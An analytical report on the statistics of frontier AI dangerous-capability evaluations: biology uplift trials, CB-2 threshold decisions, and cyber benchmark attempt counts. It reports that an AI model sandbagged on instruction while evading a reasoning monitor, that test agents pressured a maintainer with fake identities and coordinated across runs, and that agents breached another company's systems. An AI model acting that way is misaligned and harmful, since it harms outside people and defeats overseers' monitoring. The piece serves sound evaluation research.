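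Participants assembling DNA had trouble choosing among answers. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the comparison group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

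Automated question sets leave out most of the interaction between a person and a model. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about laboratory virology, many with images, written by experts who know the right terms and what information to include. A novice may not know what to ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on this test, while human experts averaged 0.22. The score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much of that knowledge a novice could use.

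Hong and colleagues suggest that question sets overestimate how much a model helps novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more practised users could achieve. Evaluators therefore need to decide which users they are worried about, because a trial with novices can't set an upper limit for a skilled team, nor can a question set for anyone doing hands-on work.

### Smaller trials and tabletop exercises

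Most public studies of people using models in biology have tested written plans or searches for information. Hong and colleagues found that the few earlier trials with hands-on laboratory work either had at most ten participants or covered only a short task. With five people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed with the model than without it. A trial this small can detect a dramatic effect but is almost useless for ruling one out.

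Developers also run uplift trials. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists Anthropic's trials of two tasks, on virology protocols and a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran a tabletop exercise, in which people plan a project without doing the laboratory work. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one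 of the specialist teams on every measure.

Five teams are too few to establish Frontier Design Group's conclusion, which Anthropic shared, that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. Even if specialists had no advantage, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten by chance, so no ranking could have shown an advantage at the usual 5% significance level. The exercise also couldn't measure how much the model helps a team, because all five teams had it. It measured only how much specialist knowledge helps teams that have the model.

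Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

### Deciding that Mythos 5.1 lacked a capability

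Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop them. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2.

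The model did well on the two automated tests that Anthropic considers relevant to this threshold, so failed tests were not the reason. In one, it had to predict and improve the properties of RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared eight of its attempts with those of 57 skilled people. The model's average beat at least three-quarters of them on both parts of the task, and one of the eight attempts beat the best person on prediction. In the other test, the model predicted which altered virus shells would assemble, and beat a specialised protein model without using any training data.

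The case that the model lacked the capability came from experts in biological and chemical defence. They tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

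Reviewers also consistently reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to return to the same design however they prompted it, and presented overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it. They said some of its mistakes took considerable expertise to catch. According to Anthropic, better prompting and software partly fixed these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

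That is more informative than an equal number of failed runs, because an expert can explain why the model failed and try to work around the problem. But the sample is small. By the formula for an unbroken run of failures, if three experts all withhold the top rating, up to 63% of similar experts could still award it. Anthropic also did much of this work with an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse. It suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which modestly lowered its confidence.

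A full uplift trial for this threshold would be hard to run at any size. It would compare teams that have a model with teams that have a world-leading specialist, and by Anthropic's definition only a few such specialists exist.

### The outside review of September 2026

An outside review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but objected that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. It asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and to develop new automated tests, since it found none that Anthropic had introduced for this threshold after May.

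The review also argued that the RNA test may have given the model too small a budget. The model had 1 million tokens, worth about $50, and two hours of computing time, while the human participants had two to three hours of skilled labour. Anthropic's own results support this concern. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 reports on eight attempts by an older model, along with 2 million tokens and 24 hours, the model improved on every measure. Those results don't separate the effect of the reports from that of the larger budget, so the review's request for scores at several budgets seems reasonable.

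Its strongest criticism was that no third party had assessed the biological evidence, although outside organisations had tested the model in other areas. Giving independent reviewers the experts' full comments would be especially useful here, because readers can't recalculate a judgement the way they can a success rate.

A mistaken conclusion would do less harm because Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than those on its weaker models anyway. It had done the same for the previous model, Mythos 5. In that model's system card, Anthropic called the decision about the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. When the evidence is this uncertain, it is more sensible to add safeguards without waiting for proof of the capability.

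### Mythos 5.2 and the problem of small steps

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of a larger tabletop exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

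The evidence against the capability again concerned quality. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described subtle but pervasive failures of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Teams also had serious trouble with the software and tools around the model. Evaluators should fix such problems and repeat the exercise before treating the low scores as the model's limit.

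Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought that such a modest improvement probably hadn't carried the model over the threshold. But he wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first point is a fair criticism of any negative conclusion. If evaluators don't say in advance which result would count as crossing a threshold, each new model can look only slightly better than the last, and they never have to explain why the latest improvement isn't enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold, which makes successive decisions harder to compare.

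Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the outside organisations UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. The September review had recommended checking a developer's whole argument that a capability is missing, which is different from testing the model.

### Slow, small and soon out of date

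Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. Even a much faster team would struggle to keep up. Mythos 5.2 came out 69 days after the system card for Mythos 5.1. An eight-week trial starting the day that card was published would have ended less than two weeks before the new release, even with no time set aside for recruitment or analysis.

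An old trial can still help planners choose the size of the next one, because its comparison group shows how often novices succeed with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues assumed a rate almost three times too high, so their trial was too small. Later researchers should still use a new comparison group, because the recruits, the laboratory and the internet may all have changed.

Counting partial progress can help with small samples, since most participants complete some steps even when few finish the task. But a model that helps people start a task may not help them finish it, so evaluators would still need to measure completion.

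Small trials are also better at detecting a large jump in capability, which is Mowshowitz's main worry, than gradual improvement. If a new model raised novices' completion rate from 6.6% to 30%, a trial with about 42 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. A laboratory that repeated such a trial with new recruits every few months would probably notice a jump that large, but could miss several modest improvements in a row.

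## How many attempts published safety assessments have used

Evaluators could repeat automated hacking tests hundreds of times, because the tests need no human participants and a program can usually check the result. The assessments published in 2026 rarely used close to that many attempts. Assessors who state the number of attempts per task usually report between three and twelve, and several prominent results were published without the number.

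On Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, Anthropic gave earlier Claude models 30 attempts at each challenge and later models 10. If a model never solves a challenge, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 9.5% after 30 attempts and 26% after 10. The reduction does little harm when a model solves nearly every challenge, but it weakens the evidence that the model can't solve the rest.

### Attempts, limits and scoring rules

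The table below compares tests from four assessors. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the institute's first results for that model, from April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers the institute's tests of a newer version in May. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws in real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's own tests, and Irregular tested the same model independently. The run counts for the simulated network Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

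Several of the tests are new here:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and a program checks 16 stages of progress.
- ExploitGym sets a similar task with hundreds of flaws in a wider range of software.
- SCONE-bench asks a model to steal simulated funds from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain.
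- Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can break software of the kind that isolates untrusted code.
- FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and CyScenarioBench uses long attacks with many stages.

A dash marks a detail missing from the text of the publication.

| Assessor and date (2026) | Model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Scoring rule | Result |
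|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, April | Mythos Preview | Expert-level hacking exercises | 5 | 50 million tokens | Average | 73% |
| UK AISI, April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million tokens | Completed runs | 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI, April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | – | 100 million tokens | Completed runs | None |
| UK AISI, May, from Help Net Security | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 10 | – | Completed runs | 6 of 10 |
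| UK AISI, May, from Help Net Security | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 10 | – | Completed runs | 3 of 10 |
| Cheng and colleagues, May | Mythos Preview | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 3 in each of two variants | 300 turns | Full attack at least once | 21 of 41 |
| Cheng and colleagues, May | Mythos Preview | ExploitGym, 898 flaws | – | 2 hours | Attack through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 |
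| Cheng and colleagues, May | Mythos Preview | SCONE-bench, 12 contracts | 8 | – | Best of eight | 12 of 12 |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 5 | – | Stages reached in any attempt | 100% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench, 262 tasks built from 19 programs | 4 | – | Solved at least once | 99.2% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | – | – | – | 10 of 22 |
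| Irregular, September | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | – | – | – | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular, September | GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | – | – | Average; at least once | 59%; 9 of 10 |
| Irregular, September | GPT-6 Astra | Atomic Challenges, 22 short tasks | – | – | Solved at least once | 20 of 22 |
| UK AISI, December, from Mathur | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | – | Completed attacks | 12 of 12 |
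| UK AISI, December, from Mathur | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 12, one cut short | – | Completed attacks | 11 of 11 |

The number of attempts can't explain why Astra scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, because Astra had only five attempts at each flaw, while Mythos Preview had up to six across the two variants. Astra's perfect score probably reflects greater ability, with some help from its training data. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

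Mythos Preview failed every attempt at a full attack on 20 of the 41 flaws. If the two variants are about equally hard, six failures put the 95% upper limit on its success rate for each of those flaws at 39%. On SCONE-bench, eight failures on a contract put the same limit at 31%. So failing every attempt in either test is weak evidence that a persistent attacker would fail.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues counted 157 successes on ExploitGym when the model had to use the intended flaw, but 226 when it could use any route into the target. The stricter rule measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the larger number is more relevant to risk because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. OpenAI later ran a revised version of the test with 869 flaws, a token cap and no time limit, so its results aren't directly comparable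 with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's ExploitBench rule also combines partial progress from different attempts. If one attempt reaches six stages and another reaches four different ones, the model gets credit for ten. This is reasonable for someone trying not to underestimate a model, because a user could learn from both attempts, but it would overstate what the model typically does in one run.

Whether a model reaches a warning level can also depend on how its refusals are scored, regardless of how many attempts it had. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on work with biological threats, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes raised the score to 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and six wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 would give 38 out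 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the warning level.

### Where the missing numbers matter

Readers don't need the number of attempts when the conclusion is that a model has a capability. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly because the model found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack on it in 29 hours. The browser build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

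OpenAI decided that Astra fell short of the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on a test in which the model had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to finding 32 of them, but the description of the test doesn't include the number of attempts. If Astra had one attempt at each bug, the upper limit on its success rate for any bug it missed would be 95%, at the 95% confidence level. A few more attempts might have raised the score considerably, or hardly at all.

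The same problem affects the hardest tasks in Irregular's assessment, the seven Elite challenges in FrontierCyber, none of which Astra solved. Even if Astra had unlimited attempts at each and the seven were a random sample of Elite-level challenges, it could still be capable of solving up to 35% of challenges at that level. Because the number of attempts is unknown, no one outside Irregular can calculate an upper limit on Astra's success rate on any single challenge.

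Evaluators can't rely on predicted difficulty to decide where to stop testing. Astra solved 39% of FrontierCyber's Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. An evaluator who stopped after poor results on the Medium challenges would have missed some of the model's most serious successes.

OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts more carefully when it tests safeguards. In one test, an automated attacker repeatedly tries to get dangerous help from the model, adapting to each answer. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them. A similar plot for Sandbox Bench would help readers judge whether Astra was close to breaking any of the 12 targets it didn't break.

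### What ten attempts can distinguish

Attempt counts are clearest for UK AISI's simulated networks, but ten runs leave the success rate very uncertain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of these networks, The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. Help Net Security reports the institute's later figure of three of ten. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for two successes and about 7% to 65% for three, so the correction hardly changes what readers can conclude.

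The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack six times, and the first version three times. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes were split between them by chance, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The result on this network alone is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

Small differences on the shorter hacking exercises are no more conclusive. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks in UK AISI's April evaluation, but 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. The set of tasks may have changed between the two evaluations. A reader could rank either model first, depending on which Mythos Preview score they used.

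UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, so the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is 78%.

That limit applies only to the network as UK AISI set it up. According to Help Net Security, a mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and one of Windows' main password protections was switched off for technical reasons. These conditions made the task easier, and more runs wouldn't have corrected for them.

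### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery in a plant. In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, and neither could GPT-5.5. About a month after Mythos Preview launched, UK AISI tested a version that succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes this version as newer. The Decoder reports that no other model had passed the test before.

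The first version may already have been able to do the task occasionally and failed in April by chance. A reader who took the April result to mean that the model lacked the capability might instead conclude that the new version had gained it.

UK AISI's April post doesn't state how many attempts the first version had at Cooling Tower, but it had ten at The Last Ones, so ten is a reasonable guess. Ten failures would put the 95% upper limit on its success rate at 26%, only slightly below the 30% that the newer version achieved. They would be good evidence against a 50% success rate, which would produce ten straight failures only about 0.1% of the time, but a model with a 20% success rate would fail all ten attempts 11% of the time.

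The next table shows how the conclusion depends on the missing number. The last column gives the chance that the newer version would get all three successes if the two versions were equally capable.

| Failures by the first version | 95% upper limit on its success rate | Chance that the newer version gets all three successes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
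| 30 | 9.5% | 1% |

With five or ten earlier failures, luck remains a plausible explanation. With 30, it would be hard to believe.

The results from The Last Ones strengthen the evidence that the newer version was better. Suppose again that the first version had ten attempts at each network. Between them, the two versions then completed The Last Ones nine times and Cooling Tower three times, and the newer version accounted for nine of those 12 successes. If the versions were equally capable on each network, the newer one would get at least nine of the 12 only about 3% of the time. So the newer version was probably better, although the Cooling Tower result alone doesn't establish that.

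This comparison also assumes that both versions had the same token budget and tools. In April, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and the institute expected further gains from a larger budget. If it raised the limit in May, the extra tokens could explain some of the successes.

Running both versions again under identical conditions would be the best way to separate these explanations. If the first version's true success rate were 5% and the newer one's were 30%, about 35 runs of each would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the first version's rate were 15%, the test would need about 130 runs of each. If the evaluators also gave the first version a larger token budget, they could measure how much of the gain came from extra tokens.

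UK AISI found that the first version failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the network, which even a precise success rate wouldn't show. It warned that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. To test that skill, evaluators could start the model beyond the office computers. Those runs would be much more informative about the case where an attacker already has access to the control system than more failures on the office computers would be.

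### What the rules require

None of the main developer frameworks, the EU's code or the US guidance on benchmarks sets a minimum number of attempts. They mostly describe in words how hard evaluators should try.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet the company's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability in two ways. It can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition specifies how often the model must succeed. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, evaluators should approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get from the model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds.

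Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework asks evaluators to equip a model with scaffolds and other additions, so that the tests reflect systems people are likely to build with it. Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy asked evaluators to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Version 3 of the policy moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards a broader argument about risk. A required number of attempts fits less naturally into that approach, because no single test decides the outcome.

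Some earlier frameworks specified how often to repeat a whole evaluation. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase and six months. A developer could follow either schedule and still give the model only one attempt at each task.

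The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, probably comes closest to a standard for attempts. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation and to matching what realistic misusers could get out of a model. If those misusers could make 100 attempts, an evaluator who made ten would struggle to argue that the test matched them. Under the code, evaluators must still decide how many attempts such misusers could make.

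It also asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly. The test doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but if a model did, requiring more attempts wouldn't solve the problem.

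In the United States, NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations is voluntary and lets evaluators choose the number of runs. That flexibility is sensible, because a number that suits a cheap programming exercise would cost too much for a simulated corporate network. Requiring evaluators to publish the number they used would not create this problem.

### Money and time

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A single run costs little, but evaluators need 285 failures on a single task to conclude that an attacker who makes ten attempts at it has less than a 10% chance of success.

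Zero Energy gives a rough idea of what 285 long runs would take. The estimates below use Help Net Security's figures for the median cost and duration of the Astra models' successful runs.

| Model | Median run | Cost of 285 runs | Time with 20 runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours, $168 | about $48,000 | about 9 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours, $429 | about $122,000 | about 25 days |

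These are probably underestimates, because a successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, while a failed run may continue until it uses up its budget. A large developer could easily pay for this on a few important tasks, but it would be much harder for an institute that had to test every new model on dozens of tasks.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first try and in every later run, once in just over five hours. The institute can now use the network to compare how quickly models succeed, but it needs a harder one to find the limits of what the strongest models can do.

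Outside testers often have less time than the developer. UK AISI couldn't finish its planned agent tests of whether GPT-6 Astra might evade monitoring, and said in OpenAI's system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. UK AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

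Developers can delay a release when they think the risk is high enough. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. That would have been enough time for hundreds of runs on a network like Zero Energy, given enough computers and staff.

### When testing itself becomes dangerous

Each additional attempt also gives a model another opportunity to cause harm during the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking evaluation with 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, using fake identities to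 pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten runs. If every run had the same 21% chance of such behaviour, ten runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one case. This estimate is rough because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. Allowing more attempts makes an evaluation more likely to reveal rare successes, but also more likely to produce rare accidents.

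The attempts in this incident were also not independent. One agent left public messages on the software-sharing site GitHub, offering to cooperate with others working on the same task and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. A test with internet access therefore needs a way to stop one run from helping the next, or 100 attempts may be closer to one very long attempt.

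UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and ended the runs within an hour of the security alert. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most evaluations around the start of October, about two months after the incident. By then it had tightened its control of internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed its test design.

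OpenAI had a related problem when agents working on ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. An evaluation programme that depends on thousands of attempts therefore needs to secure its test systems before using more tokens.

Security measures can also make the test less realistic. Mathur reports that UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, whereas an attacker could download tools and look up technical details. The Astra models succeeded anyway, so the restriction didn't hide their ability on that network. If a future model fails under the same conditions, evaluators will have to consider whether it lacked the skill or only something it could have found online. They could reduce this uncertainty by copying common tools and documentation into the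 closed network, which would give the model many of an attacker's resources without letting it reach real people.
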